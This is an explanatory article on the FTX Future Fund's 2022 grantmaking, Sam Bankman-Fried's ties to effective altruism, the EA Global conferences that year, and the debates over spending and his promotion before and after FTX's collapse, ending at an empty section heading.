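# Sam Bankman-Fried and the FTX Future Fund at EA Global in 2022

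## EA Global, FTX and the Future Fund before the collapse

Sam Bankman-Fried is an American cryptocurrency entrepreneur who in 2022 became one of the two largest funders of effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. His money came from FTX, the exchange he co-founded in 2019. Much of what he gave the movement went through the Future Fund, a grantmaking programme that opened in February 2022 and closed that November, when FTX went bankrupt. Some of the people who received or recommended its grants also attended EA Global, the movement's main conference series, and later accounts often fail to separate Bankman-Fried's own appearances at the conferences from the fund's grants to people who attended them. EA funding was also growing independently of FTX, because Open Philanthropy, the large funder backed by Dustin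 Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, was expanding its giving.

### The conferences

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord founded in Oxford in 2012, runs the EA Global (EAG) conferences. There were three in 2015, in Mountain View, Oxford and Melbourne. A typical event lasts a weekend and includes talks and workshops, but attendees spend much of their time in one-to-one meetings that they arrange with each other. For people looking for a job, a collaborator or a funder, these meetings tend to matter more than the talks.

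Applicants describe their involvement with effective altruism and what they hope to get from the event, and CEA's staff decide whom to admit. Those admitted can ask CEA for help with travel costs.

EAGx conferences belong to the same family. Local teams organise them with CEA's support, and they are more open to newcomers, so a student who has only recently come across the movement is more likely to start there than at an EA Global. The 2022 calendar included these six events:

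| Conference | Place | Dates in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| EAGxOxford | Oxford | 26–27 March |
| EAGxBoston | Boston | 1–3 April |
| EA Global: London | London | 15–17 April |
| EAGxPrague | Prague | 13–15 May |
| EA Global: San Francisco | San Francisco | 29–31 July |
| EA Global: Washington, D.C. | Washington, D.C. | 23–25 September |

The last of them ended less than seven weeks before FTX filed for bankruptcy.

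### Bankman-Fried's ties to the movement

Bankman-Fried was an effective altruist before he was rich. As a student, he took up earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the income. After graduating from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2014, he worked as a trader at Jane Street Capital and gave away around half his salary.

He left Jane Street in September 2017, moved to Berkeley and worked from October to November as director of development at CEA, the charity that ran EA Global. He then started a trading firm, Alameda Research, with Tara Mac Aulay, who also came from CEA. He sat on CEA's board until 2019, years before he had a foundation that could fund it. In the spring of 2019 he launched FTX, which grew quickly enough to make him a billionaire. Some people who had worked with him in Alameda's early days had warned others in the movement about his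 conduct, but by 2022 he was the movement's best-known example of earning to give.

### How the Future Fund worked

The Future Fund was part of the FTX Foundation, which Bankman-Fried mostly financed, with major contributions from his colleagues Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh. The fund's team wrote in *Announcing the Future Fund* that it planned to distribute at least $100 million in 2022 and thought it could in principle deploy up to $1 billion. The fund's stated purpose was to improve humanity's long-term prospects, in line with longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Its areas of interest included the safe development of artificial intelligence, catastrophic biological risks, economic growth, relations between great powers, and effective altruism itself.

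Very few people ran the Future Fund. Nick Beckstead, who had come from Open Philanthropy, was chief executive. The launch post listed three other team members, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ketan Ramakrishnan and MacAskill, and Avital Balwit had joined by June. MacAskill, though listed as part of the team, was an unpaid adviser. He was also a co-founder of CEA, which would receive one of the fund's largest grants.

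A handful of people cannot easily find and judge $100 million worth of projects in ten months, and the fund mainly set out to study that problem. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Future Fund June 2022 Update* that the primary objective for the year was to test new funding models. The fund distributed money through three channels.

The first was an open call, which ran from 28 February to 21 March. It began with a list of project ideas, a short application form and a burst of publicity on Twitter, and drew more than 1,700 applications. Initial reviewers scored each one out of ten and gave 20% of them six or more. The fund backed 18% of that group. In all, it funded 69 applications, or 4% of the total. Most applicants had an answer within about two weeks, but about one application in eight took longer, in some cases considerably.

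Beckstead and colleagues were lukewarm about the results of the open call. They had hoped to attract technology founders and others from outside their circle, but most of the applications that interested them came from people already working in the fund's areas or in the effective altruism community. A reader fairly objected under the post that three weeks was too short for an outsider with a full-time job to hear about the call and develop a fundable idea.

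Regranting, which the team liked best, was designed to rely on personal networks. The fund gave chosen individuals budgets from which they could recommend grants. The FTX Future Fund's *Announcing the Future Fund's regranting program* described a first cohort of 21 part-time grantmakers, with budgets typically between $250,000 and a few million dollars. In early April the programme expanded to more than 100 regrantors, with budgets then starting at $100,000. More than 50 other people, called grant recommenders, had no budget but could submit suggestions through a streamlined form. Staff gave these suggestions some deference.

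A regrantor who found a promising person or project sent a recommendation to the fund. The staff screened it for harms, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, and otherwise approved it by default, usually within 72 hours. The fund paid regrantors according to the volume and quality of their grants, and part of that pay depended on whether the fund later supported the same projects itself. Regrantors therefore had a financial reason to look for people to fund, although more than half had made no grants by mid-June.

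The fund's own account offers no direct evidence that this happened at EA Global, though it plausibly could have at a conference built around one-to-one meetings. Beckstead and colleagues described the origin of only one case in detail. A regrantor read an article on the Biological Weapons Convention by Braden Leach, a law student at Berkeley, and got in touch. The fund approved a $175,000 grant within 24 hours, in time for Leach to choose biosecurity work over a pending offer from a law firm.

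The FTX Future Fund did not publish a list of its regrantors. In the comments on its post, one person asked for a list searchable by subject. Others replied that a public list would bring regrantors too many requests and make the system easy to game. Another worried that it would harm regrantors' social lives, since any new acquaintance might seem to be "sucking up for cash", but acknowledged that secrecy risked nepotism and weak accountability. An attendee at a 2022 conference could be talking to a regrantor with a six-figure budget without knowing it.

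In the third and simplest channel, the staff themselves found projects they thought were good and funded them through grants and investments, much as an ordinary foundation would. They did not regard this as an experiment, and expected that other funders would have supported the best of these projects anyway.

### What the fund gave, and to whom

By mid-June 2022 the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. The breakdown below comes from the same update. Its dollar figures are rounded, so the columns do not add up exactly.

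| Channel | Grants | Total | Of which "Artificial Intelligence" | Grants under $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open call | 69 | $26–27 million | 15 ($5 million) | 6 |
| Regranting | 168 | $31 million | 60 ($11 million) | 110 |
| Staff-led | 25 | $73 million | 1 ($5 million) | 3 |
| All | 262 | $132 million | 76 ($20 million) | 119 |

More than half of the money went to 25 staff-led grants, which averaged almost $3 million each. Regranting accounted for most of the grants but less than a quarter of the money. The 119 grants below $50,000 totaled about $2 million, and nearly all of them were regrants. Many went to people early in their careers, including more than 20 university students who received $3,000 to $20,000 for summer research and study, mostly in AI safety. Small grants like these could make the fund seem to be everywhere at a gathering of young effective altruists, though they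 made up less than 2% of its spending.

The FTX Future Fund reported 76 grants worth $20 million, or about 15% of the money, in a category called "Artificial Intelligence". Most of this probably went to safety work in a broad sense, since the launch post had defined the fund's interest as the *safe* development of AI. The fund gave no separate figure for AI safety, though summaries of the fund sometimes do. The largest category by value was effective altruism, at $34 million, followed by biological risk and recovery from catastrophe, at $30 million.

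About $14 million of the money for effective altruism went to CEA for general support, which is the clearest financial link between the fund and EA Global. The fund said the activities it would pay for included running conferences, supporting student groups and maintaining online resources, but did not state how much was for each. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong and hosts events, received $2 million. One regrant funded $100,000 in prizes for essays criticising effective altruism, when some members were already uneasy about how freely the movement was spending.

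Published totals for the fund differ, mostly because they refer to different dates. Fortune (2022) reported $160 million in awards by 1 September, including $13.9 million for CEA. That fits the June figures well, since the team then expected to make about $25 million more in grants soon. *Future Fund*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, gives a total of around $100 million. This is lower than the fund's own count from June, so it is best set aside. All of these figures are for awards and do not show how much recipients had received when FTX failed.

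The Future Fund's open call closed five days before EAGxOxford, and in June the team had no plans for another in the coming months, so nobody at any of the six events could apply through it. Regranting reached its full size in early April, around the time of EAGxBoston, and its trial period was due to end at the end of September, a few days after the Washington conference. For most of the 2022 season, then, the usual way to get money from the Future Fund was to be noticed by a regrantor, a grant recommender or the staff.

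### The collapse

In early November 2022, doubts about the finances of FTX and Alameda set off a rush of withdrawals that the exchange could not meet. The Future Fund's team resigned together on 10 November, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried on seven counts of fraud, conspiracy and money laundering in November 2023, and in March 2024 the judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit about $11 billion. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction on 12 June 2026, the same week he applied for a presidential pardon, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026). He had argued that the trial judge wrongly excluded evidence that his investments were sound and that investors would eventually have got their money back. ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court*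 (2026) reports that the judges answered that prosecutors did not have to prove he intended to cause a loss, because the fraud on customers was complete once he had moved their money to Alameda. In September he asked the US Supreme Court to review both the conviction and the forfeiture, according to Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*. No decision had been reported by early December 2026.

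## What programmes, recordings and eyewitnesses show of the 2022 conferences

No known public record shows Bankman-Fried giving a talk, joining a panel or holding office hours at any of the six conferences in 2022. The same is true of Nick Beckstead, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Avital Balwit and Ketan Ramakrishnan of the Future Fund. Any of them may still have spoken or attended, because the surviving records cover only some of the sessions.

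### Talks and career fairs

Recordings are the best public evidence. Attendees in San Francisco saw the session list in Swapcard, a networking app for ticket holders, but CEA later put many talks on YouTube. The podcast EA Talks republishes these videos as audio. Together, its episode page and two catalogues, *Explore every episode of the podcast EA Talks* and *Explore every episode of EA Talks*, list at least 40 sessions from five of the six conferences. None of the titles or descriptions mentions Bankman-Fried, FTX, the Future Fund or its four staff members.

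| Conference in 2022 | Sessions | Some of the speakers |
|---|---|---|
| EAGxOxford | 12 | William MacAskill opened, with the organisers |
| EAGxBoston | 2 | Jessica McCurdy on student groups, Kevin Esvelt on pandemics |
| EA Global: London | 6 | Amy Labenz of CEA and MacAskill opened |
| EAGxPrague | 0 | |
| EA Global: San Francisco | 15 | MacAskill and Toby Ord opened; Elie Hassenfeld and Olivia Larsen of the charity evaluator GiveWell closed |
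| EA Global: Washington, D.C. | 5 | The journalists Matthew Yglesias and Kelsey Piper closed |

Prague is a gap in the evidence. Nathan and Darnell (2023) did not list it among the conferences when they announced the recordings in *2022 EA conference talks are now live* in January 2023, though they expected to add more. The London and San Francisco sessions came out as podcasts between June and October 2022, before anyone had a reason to hide an appearance by Bankman-Fried. The Oxford sessions came out in November, some of them after the collapse, so his absence from those is slightly weaker evidence that he did not appear. The session descriptions are only two or three sentences long and would be unlikely to record a speaker mentioning the fund in passing.

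MacAskill, the fund's adviser, opened three of the six conferences. In London he encouraged people to be ambitious, called the opportunity to do good an enormous responsibility and discussed some risks to the movement's culture. The only grants in that session's description are for planned EAGx events in Mexico and India, which Labenz announced.

Some evidence suggests that MacAskill did not use these talks to praise his donor. A later compilation of his public remarks about Bankman-Fried from before 11 November 2022 has ten entries, and none comes from an EA Global, although the search covered talks as well as articles, interviews and social media. But the compiler worked for Forethought, the research foundation that MacAskill directed, and warned that the search would have missed some quotes.

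Other sessions covered funding or the fund's areas of interest. In London, a panel discussed how founders, employees and funders could recognise good new projects. In San Francisco, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, spent more than an hour discussing the jobs he most wanted longtermists to take. In *Preparing for a World in which Thousands Can Unleash New Pandemics*, at EAGxBoston, Esvelt described where people without a background in biology could help prevent catastrophic biological threats.

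It is unknown whether FTX or the Future Fund had a stand at the London or San Francisco career fairs, because no list of exhibitors has turned up for either. The organisers promised "a scaled career fair" in *EA Global*, their notice for the London conference. Eli Nathan of CEA, replying to Eevee's (2022) *What time does EAG San Francisco start and end?*, said a careers fair would begin there on the Friday evening.

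Bankman-Fried did talk about his giving on podcasts that year. *Sam Bankman-Fried on taking a high-risk approach to crypto and doing good* (Wiblin and Harris, 2022) covered his plans for his fortune and his view that the movement focused too much on AI safety and too little on causes such as political intervention. According to *I interviewed Sam Bankman-Fried on my podcast!*, the host of The Lunar Society asked him why he had set up a new foundation when he could have given through Open Philanthropy, and what would count as failure for the Future Fund. Someone at a 2022 conference could easily have known his opinions in detail without ever seeing him in person.

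### Benjamin Todd's talk in 2021

The clearest case of an EA Global speaker presenting Bankman-Fried as an example comes from EA Global: London in 2021, where Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, gave a talk on the state of effective altruism. He estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion to the movement, almost five times as much as in 2015, but warned that his figures could be wrong by a factor of five in either direction. He attributed much of the growth to the fortunes of Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried.

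Todd then argued that effective altruists should aim higher. In 2015, he said, the movement had only around 1,000 highly engaged members, and one of them had since become the richest person in the world under 30. He called those "pretty good odds". He acknowledged that Bankman-Fried came from a privileged background, with two Stanford law professors for parents, but thought his ambition had probably been necessary too: he had taken the idea of becoming a billionaire more seriously than almost anyone else in the movement. His money was also a reason for others to be ambitious, because it could help pay for "megaprojects" capable of spending $100 million a year well, when many existing projects would have struggled to spend $10 million.

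The argument about odds was weak even before FTX failed. Todd chose the case because it had succeeded, and a single success is little evidence of other people's chances. The rest of the talk was more careful. He told his audience to limit their downsides before aiming high, and said that his earlier references to a "funding overhang" had wrongly made money sound easy to get. He also said that people who were earning to give should apply for jobs in grantmaking, research or management to see whether anything suited them better.

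The talk had a second life in 2022. The podcast released it on 4 June, between the Prague and San Francisco conferences.

### The stickers

At EA Global: London in April 2022, an attendee handed out stickers of Bankman-Fried on a beanbag with the words "what would SBF do?". Most people there would probably have understood the picture, because he was known for sleeping at the office. 80,000 Hours had also mentioned his beanbag, veganism and roommates in the introduction to its interview with him, released on 14 April, the day before the conference opened.

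The stickers became controversial in March 2023, when EA Forum users were arguing about whether the movement's leaders had promoted Bankman-Fried too heavily. One user asked for specific examples. A commenter replied that "they" had distributed hundreds of flyers and stickers of him at the London conference, and asked whether that did not seem "a tad culty". Because the discussion was about leaders, readers would naturally take "they" to mean the organisers.

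That was wrong. Another user replied that the stickers were not an official part of the conference and that an individual attendee had printed them. The commenter edited the post to say that the attendee had acted without the organisers' consent. In July the commenter added a note of regret at the top, pointing to a longer apology for getting important information wrong and being too harsh. In the apology, the commenter also told whoever had made the stickers that they had good intentions and that it "wasn't a big deal at all".

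The number of stickers is uncertain. The figure of "hundreds", which later retellings repeat, comes from the same comment that got the organisers' role wrong. Another attendee remembered people talking about the stickers but never saw one.

The meaning of the stickers is also disputed. They can be read as sincere admiration for Bankman-Fried as someone to imitate. The attendee who never saw one had heard that they were a joke, and thought it was about the accusation that effective altruism is a cult. On this reading, the slogan adapts "What would Jesus do?" to cast him as the glorious leader, and outsiders later mistook the joke for an admission that the movement was a cult. The commenter who called the stickers culty also recalled finding them "kinda funny (if weird and inadvisable)" at the time.

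Another commenter later thought the episode revealing on either reading, because a joke about Bankman-Fried's standing only works if he has that standing. That seems right about the attendees, but the episode is almost no evidence about the organisers, who had no part in it.

### Whether leaders put him "on a pedestal"

The wider argument began with a forum user who was willing to excuse the movement's leaders for taking Bankman-Fried's money, since charities often accept donations from people of doubtful character. But the user could not understand why anyone had put Bankman-Fried "on a pedestal" as a moral example and tied the movement's reputation to his. A sceptic asked whether leaders had really done that, and could think of little evidence beyond the 80,000 Hours interview.

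The critics' best examples were written or recorded before the collapse, so they don't depend on anyone's memory. When FTX failed, 80,000 Hours was featuring Bankman-Fried on its homepage, and its introductory article profiled him and two other people. Both pages linked to a longer profile, dating from 2014 and regularly updated since, that credited him with "a pretty staggering impact". The critics also cited Todd's 2021 talk.

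Forethought's compilation records that MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that Bankman-Fried's decision to earn to give was "really the important impact" of his MIT talk. In an essay on funding, MacAskill wrote that it was "awesome" that Bankman-Fried was a vegan and drove a Corolla. He also told the economist Steven Levitt, on the podcast *People I (Mostly) Admire*, that his old worry about lucrative careers corrupting people did not seem to be coming true among committed effective altruists, and he named Bankman-Fried as the biggest success story. That remark comes closest to treating Bankman-Fried as a moral example, because it uses him as evidence that people can become very rich and keep their principles.

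Defenders thought most of this was ordinary. They said Bankman-Fried was the obvious example of a career path that 80,000 Hours recommended, and that the charity had praised plenty of other people in more than 150 podcast episodes and many changing profiles. They thought he stood out in retrospect mainly because journalists and the public are interested in billionaires. One defender saw nothing odd in inviting such a large donor to leaders' discussions. Critics had also cited private messages in which MacAskill vouched for Bankman-Fried to Elon Musk, who was then buying Twitter. The same defender replied that anyone might introduce two rich acquaintances, and that Musk could be expected to do his own checks.

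Some of the disagreement was about the phrase "on a pedestal". The person who wrote the sticker comment used it to mean that people treated Bankman-Fried as a role model, and thought this was perfectly understandable at the time, since he had apparently made $10 billion and wanted to donate it all. The main defender used it to mean raising someone above their proper place. The homepage and the interviews plainly show that leaders presented him as a role model, so the critics are right if that is the only question.

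It is harder to say whether leaders were at fault, and the answer depends on the warnings from Alameda's early days. One critic stressed that the promotion had continued after former colleagues raised concerns with leaders. A defender replied that the people who chose profiles for the 80,000 Hours website might not have heard anything bad about Bankman-Fried. Nothing from the conferences helps to decide this. The critics' specific examples include only one EA Global speech, Todd's 2021 talk, and only one item from a 2022 conference, the stickers.

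### Meetings, parties and memories

Most of what people did at these conferences was not publicly recorded. The organisers expected around 1,500 people in San Francisco, according to their attendee guide (EA Global, 2022). They recorded sessions by default only in the two theatres, and speakers there could ask them not to publish. They offered attendees a spreadsheet with information on all participants to help them arrange one-to-one meetings. Journalists could attend, but informal conversations were off the record unless the journalist asked for an interview. A regrantor could therefore have discussed possible grants all weekend without appearing in a recording or a news story.

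Attendees could also go to parties that CEA did not run. *Pre-Events and Afterparties* (2022), a guide that local effective altruists put together for the San Francisco conference, lists four for the Sunday night alone, with room for about 820 people. Lightcone Infrastructure, a Future Fund grantee, hosted one of them at an inn in Berkeley. The invitation promised drinks, music and "extensive scrutiny of whether Lightcone should buy this place". The guide lists no party given by FTX or the Future Fund. Future Fund grantees and people hoping for grants may well have met at these events, but the guide does not show what they talked about.

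Eyewitnesses could fill some of these gaps, but their accounts of the stickers date from after the collapse. The commenter who blamed "they" was upset, by their own account, and was looking for examples of hero worship. The attendee who remembered an in-joke was defending the leaders against that charge. Both may have been honest, but each remembered a version that supported their side of the argument.

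## What people wrote about money and the conferences in 2022

Rosenfeld (2022) posted *Free-spending EA might be a big problem for optics and epistemics* on the EA Forum on 12 April, nine days after EAGxBoston and three days before EA Global: London. Rosenfeld argued that the new money threatened both the movement's image and its ability to think clearly, but still believed the spending was probably very good overall and mainly wanted people to notice what could go wrong.

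### Rosenfeld's two worries

The worry about image came from conversations in which several people had asked Rosenfeld whether paying for transatlantic flights to an EA Global was a good use of the movement's money. Others doubted that sending privileged students to an Airbnb for the weekend was the most effective way to spend it. Rosenfeld now heard such complaints more often than the usual objections to effective altruism, such as whether anyone can compare charities.

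Rosenfeld thought most of these programmes were worth the money but could still do harm by appearing wasteful. Outside critics had complained, and so had committed group members and a sympathetic student. If people who dislike waste leave or never join, the movement will increasingly consist of people who don't mind it. Careful funders cannot fully prevent this, because a single careless funder can produce the story people remember.

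The second worry was that money would affect people's judgement. A few years earlier, joining effective altruism had meant giving up money and some social standing, so most members had probably thought hard first. By 2022 it offered students flights to conferences, free retreats and free dinners. Rosenfeld imagined a first-year student who reads a free copy of MacAskill's book *Doing Good Better*, then learns that organisations will pay students to run a longtermist group and fly them to conferences around the world. He wondered how much time that student would spend looking for flaws in longtermism. Rosenfeld knew several organisers who were not convinced by it but pursued the money anyway, and had heard people discuss, perhaps as a joke, pretending to be effective altruists for the free trip.

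Rosenfeld thought longtermism made the problem worse because it was the best-funded part of the movement and had the weakest feedback. People who try to influence the distant future rarely find out whether they were right, so a mistake that money encourages could last a long time. The movement would then depend heavily on the judgement of a few grantmakers.

Most of this evidence is anecdotal, and the flights are the only conference expense anyone in the essay questions. The argument about incentives is stronger because it depends mostly on students liking free travel. Rosenfeld proposed modest remedies: cheaper hotels, earlier bookings, and a clear statement that people who accept travel grants need not agree with the funder. Rosenfeld also wanted people to remember that about $5,000 could save a life elsewhere.

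Some commenters thought frugality had put people off too. One had taken the movement's reluctance to pay for retreats and dinners as a sign that its members were performing altruism instead of thinking it through. Another, who hired staff, said more candidates asked why salaries were not well above market rates than why they were so high. Neither had figures showing which reaction was more common among potential members.

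### The mood in London

The day after EA Global: London ended, Lewars (2022) wrote in *FTX/CEA* that the dominant theme of conversations there had been "some combination of anxiety and scorn about recent spending". A commenter said this loosely matched their experience. These are the most direct accounts from the time of how attendees talked about money at a 2022 conference, but they come from only two people, and someone who worries about spending is likely to have more conversations about it.

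Lewars asked FTX and CEA to publish the rough calculations behind their grants, partly because people at the conference had been misdescribing grants in good faith. The post itself may have misdescribed CEA's spending twice. Lewars repeated an anonymous student's claim that CEA had sent a group $5,000 after the group said it did not need the money, and had told the group to spend it on dinners. Jessica McCurdy of CEA replied that her team had only sent money to groups that had asked for it, though someone might have encouraged the students to ask for more. Lewars had also heard that CEA's spending on groups could reach about $50 million a year, but Max Dalton of CEA said that the groups budget for 2022 was $5.4 million.

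### MacAskill and Beckstead reply

MacAskill and Beckstead both answered the critics on 10 May, MacAskill in a long essay on the movement's funding in which he also pointed readers to his EA Global talk. He wrote in a personal capacity, but he advised the Future Fund and thanked Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and Ramakrishnan for their comments, so the two replies are not independent.

MacAskill accepted that money could do harm, but thought the movement was more likely to fail by doing too little. He estimated Bankman-Fried's fortune at $24 billion and calculated that the movement had raised more than $30 billion in potential funding for about $200 million spent on building it up. Spending just the return on that wealth would mean giving away about $2 billion a year, and few organisations working on AI or pandemics could use such sums well. He therefore thought that frugality mattered less than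 it had in 2013, when CEA's staff worked in an estate agent's basement and ate baguettes and hummus, and that saving time mattered more.

MacAskill also thought criticism was lopsided, because people notice wasteful projects but don't blame anyone for failing to start a good one. To show how little outreach cost compared with its possible benefits, he imagined spending $200 to bring someone to an introductory retreat. The money would be well spent if that person had more than a one in 500,000 chance of donating $100 million as a result. He thought the real chance was far higher, given the donors the movement had already produced. Bankman-Fried was by far the largest of these, though MacAskill said the returns looked very good even without FTX. He also warned that total funding could fall a lot, "especially if FTX crashes".

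His safeguards were mostly about conduct. He wanted people to avoid luxury, stop joking about money, close weak projects and make clear that most applicants would not get funding. He thought most of the worrying cases were careless mistakes, and that some had been distorted in the retelling. He wrote that people had complained about one organisation's conference at a very grand venue, even though the venue was comparatively cheap because a charitable foundation owned it. Those complaints partly support Rosenfeld, who had said that even worthwhile spending could damage the movement's reputation.

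A commenter under MacAskill's essay thought he had missed the biggest danger, which was that money would attract people willing to deceive others to get it. The commenter wrote that nobody could be confident whether someone who came to EA Global the following year shared the movement's aims or wanted "a big share of the pie". This differed from Rosenfeld's concern, which was mostly that sincere people would fool themselves.

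In *Some clarifications on the Future Fund's approach to grantmaking*, Beckstead (2022) answered the charge that the fund approved grants recklessly. Typically, a staff member or regrantor recommended a grant, staff screened it for legal, public-relations and other risks, and technical experts reviewed it where relevant. Another staff member then had to endorse it before a final, independent sign-off. Two people had read every application to the open call. But regrants, which made up most of the fund's grants by number, went through a lighter process that focused on possible harms. Beckstead's reassurance was therefore weakest for regrants, which were the grants that someone at a conference was most likely to hear about.

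Bankman-Fried commented within 20 minutes that he agreed with everything Beckstead had written and was proud of the team. A commenter pointed out that people could hardly criticise grants the fund had not disclosed. Bankman-Fried agreed, but said he was "a bit confused" about where the concern over unspecified grants had come from. Three days later the same commenter asked whether putting "FTX" so prominently in the fund's name had been a mistake, since a scandal at the company could hurt effective altruism, but nobody from the fund replied.

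The exchange was prominent enough that *2022 June effective altruism updates* (Nash, 2022), a monthly digest for the movement, listed both replies alongside Theo Hawking's critical essay "Bad Omens in Current Community Building".

### Why money looked easy to get at conferences

MacAskill pointed out that the Future Fund had rejected over 95% of applications to its open call. In a comment on his own post, Beckstead put the number of rejections at more than 1,600. Even so, many people thought the fund was handing out money freely.

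One commenter there argued that a high proportion of attendees at EA Global and EAGx events were grantees, so people who judged by those they met would overestimate how often applications succeeded. The commenter said the fund had made this worse by not publishing its rejection rate earlier, and that grants CEA and others were making at the same time had also contributed.

The effect could be large. Suppose that half of the 69 successful applicants went to a conference, but only one in 20 of the unsuccessful ones did. There would be about 35 successful and 80 unsuccessful applicants there. Anyone who asked them would find that 30% had been funded, although the true rate was 4%. Successful applicants also had more to talk about, because the fund gave most of the others no reasons for its decision.

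Nobody seems to have counted the grantees at any of the 2022 conferences, so the commenter's premise is an impression. Direct recipients of Future Fund money were probably a minority. The fund had made 262 grants and investments by mid-June. Even if each had gone to a different person, and all of them had attended the San Francisco conference, they would have been only about 17% of the 1,500 people expected. Including employees of organisations with grants and people funded by others would raise the figure.

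Another commenter objected that a rejection rate shows little about how selective a funder is, because it depends on who applies. For example, a Walmart in Washington, D.C. had reportedly turned down 97.4% of job applicants in 2014. The fund's own figures support this objection. Beckstead and colleagues later wrote that a large majority of applications had little to do with the fund's goals and were quick to reject, and that applications squarely within its priorities did much better. Someone at a conference who already worked on AI safety or pandemics therefore had a better chance than 4%, so the impression of easy money was more accurate for them than the overall rate suggests.

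### What EAGxBoston cost

The organisers of EAGxBoston published their costs before the San Francisco conference. They had spent $484,881.86, or $535.78 per attendee, which implies about 905 attendees. This doesn't quite match their other figures, which show that 950 people registered and 935 answered the first question of the closing survey. With 935 attendees, the cost per person would be only slightly lower, at about $519.

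The total was higher than CEA and the organisers had planned. Their first budget had assumed a smaller event, and venues and catering in Boston were expensive. The venue professionals they worked with estimated that a ticket to a similar event would cost $400 to $800. *EAGxBoston 2022*, the announcement, listed tickets at $50 and free for students, and the organisers said most attendees paid nothing.

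To justify the cost, the organisers assumed that getting one young person to commit fully to a high-impact career was worth about $1 million, if that person would not have done so otherwise. On that assumption the conference needed to produce only 0.48 of an extra career to cover its costs, or one for every 1,870 or so attendees. The organisers gave a slightly more demanding target of about 0.1% of a career per attendee, which comes to roughly one career in all. The result depends almost entirely on the value chosen:

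| Assumed value of one extra high-impact career | Extra careers needed to cover the cost | Share of 905 attendees |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 4.8 | 0.54% |
| $1 million | 0.48 | 0.054% |
| $10 million | 0.048 | 0.0054% |

The organisers based their $1 million figure on what a median graduate might earn in a lifetime. They thought this was conservative, because a high-impact career might be worth many times more. But graduates would earn those salaries anyway, so the estimate should count only the extra good they do after changing course. The organisers admitted that some changes might do no good at all. Others at CEA used much higher values. In the discussion under Lewars's post, Dalton wrote that recruiting a high performer who would not otherwise have joined was worth tens of millions of dollars. He based this partly on outside estimates that he was not sure he could share, so readers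 could not check them.

The conference must also have caused the change. Suppose that only one in ten of the people who committed to a new career afterwards did so because of the conference, and that half of those later gave up. At $1 million a career, it would then take about ten new commitments, or roughly 1% of attendees, to cover the cost. That still seems achievable for an event aimed mainly at students, but the survey cannot show that it happened. Attendees filled it in at the closing session, when they were probably at their most enthusiastic. On average, they rated their likelihood of recommending the event at 8.99 out of ten and reported 9.61 new connections. The organisers doubted how much the number of connections meant, because someone with two deep connections might be about to found an organisation, while someone with ten might only have swapped phone numbers at the afterparty.

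Covering the cost in dollars is also not enough for a movement that asks how to do the most good. At Rosenfeld's figure of about $5,000 per life, the money could have saved around 97 people. The organisers' argument works only if a new career does as much good as $1 million in donations to very effective charities, and a graduate's salary is not evidence that it does.

The budget also leaves out attendees' time. One commenter on Rosenfeld's essay valued the time of people at a party at $100 an hour. When someone objected that those people would not otherwise have been working, the commenter suggested counting about 30% of that. By the same method, 16 hours at EAGxBoston for 905 people would add about $434,000 and nearly double the cost. The conference could still have been a good use of money, and an excellent one if Dalton's figure was even roughly right, but a sceptic had little reason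 to accept that figure.

### Who paid for the conferences

The organisers in Boston, supported by CEA's events team, found that many people did not know whether to apply for travel money or what they could claim, and that applicants often left out a breakdown of their costs. Before the San Francisco conference, an attendee complained that approval had taken more than two weeks. Fares rose in the meantime, and some people had to ask for more money. The delays therefore added to travel spending, the sort of waste Rosenfeld had hoped to avoid by booking earlier.

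CEA relied mainly on large donors. According to the EA Forum's reference page *Centre for Effective Altruism*, by August 2022 the charity had received more than $34.7 million from Open Philanthropy, almost $14 million from the Future Fund, and more than $450,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, which makes grants from pooled donations. The Future Fund provided about 28% of this money. Its share of CEA's 2022 income may have been higher, because all of its money came that year, while Open Philanthropy's total had built up over several years. Open Philanthropy also supported CEA in March 2022, but its description of a later $11 million grant mentions that support without giving the amount.

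Nobody published how much each funder contributed to any of the six conferences. The Future Fund's grant was not tied to any one activity. Even if CEA had spent all of it on student groups, that could have freed other money for conferences.

Beckstead wrote on 10 May that the fund had done little "community-building" funding, all of it very recent, and that it was not the main funder of most of the spending people were complaining about. About five weeks later, effective altruism, including the CEA grant, was the fund's largest category. Both accounts can be true, because the fund did not say when it agreed to support CEA. If the grant was as recent as Beckstead implied, it probably paid for little of the conferences in Oxford, Boston and London, unless CEA was already spending in expectation of it. It could more easily have helped pay for the conferences in San Francisco and Washington.

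Rosenfeld's critics were therefore probably objecting more to Open Philanthropy's money than to Bankman-Fried's when they complained about the flights. The hope of winning a grant also attracted people, and the Future Fund mattered much more there. CEA's travel support was open to anyone admitted to a conference who needed it. Regrants went to far fewer people but could be worth much more. The fund's regrantors gave some students $3,000 to $20,000 for a summer of research, about six to 37 times what EAGxBoston spent on each attendee.

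## What was said and changed after FTX collapsed

Toby Ord, a co-founder of CEA, opened EA Global: Bay Area in February 2023, the first EA Global after the bankruptcy. He began by describing the year before. He said a second very large donor had roughly doubled the money committed to the movement, and planned to give it away faster and put more of it into projects run by effective altruists. When there was very little money, he said, people knew that those around them had not come for it, but by 2022 that had become harder to tell, and trust had suffered.

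Ord also said Bankman-Fried, the most famous person in crypto, had become the most famous person in effective altruism. He thought this had distorted how outsiders saw the movement, and even how members saw themselves. Bankman-Fried's political spending had worried him too, because one person could make the movement look partisan after it had tried for ten years to avoid that.

Rosenfeld and a commenter under MacAskill's essay had both raised Ord's point about motives in writing in the spring of 2022, so it does not rest on hindsight. Ord said that before the collapse he could not tell whether the new money's benefits outweighed its drawbacks, and that the collapse blindsided him.

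### Ord's remedy

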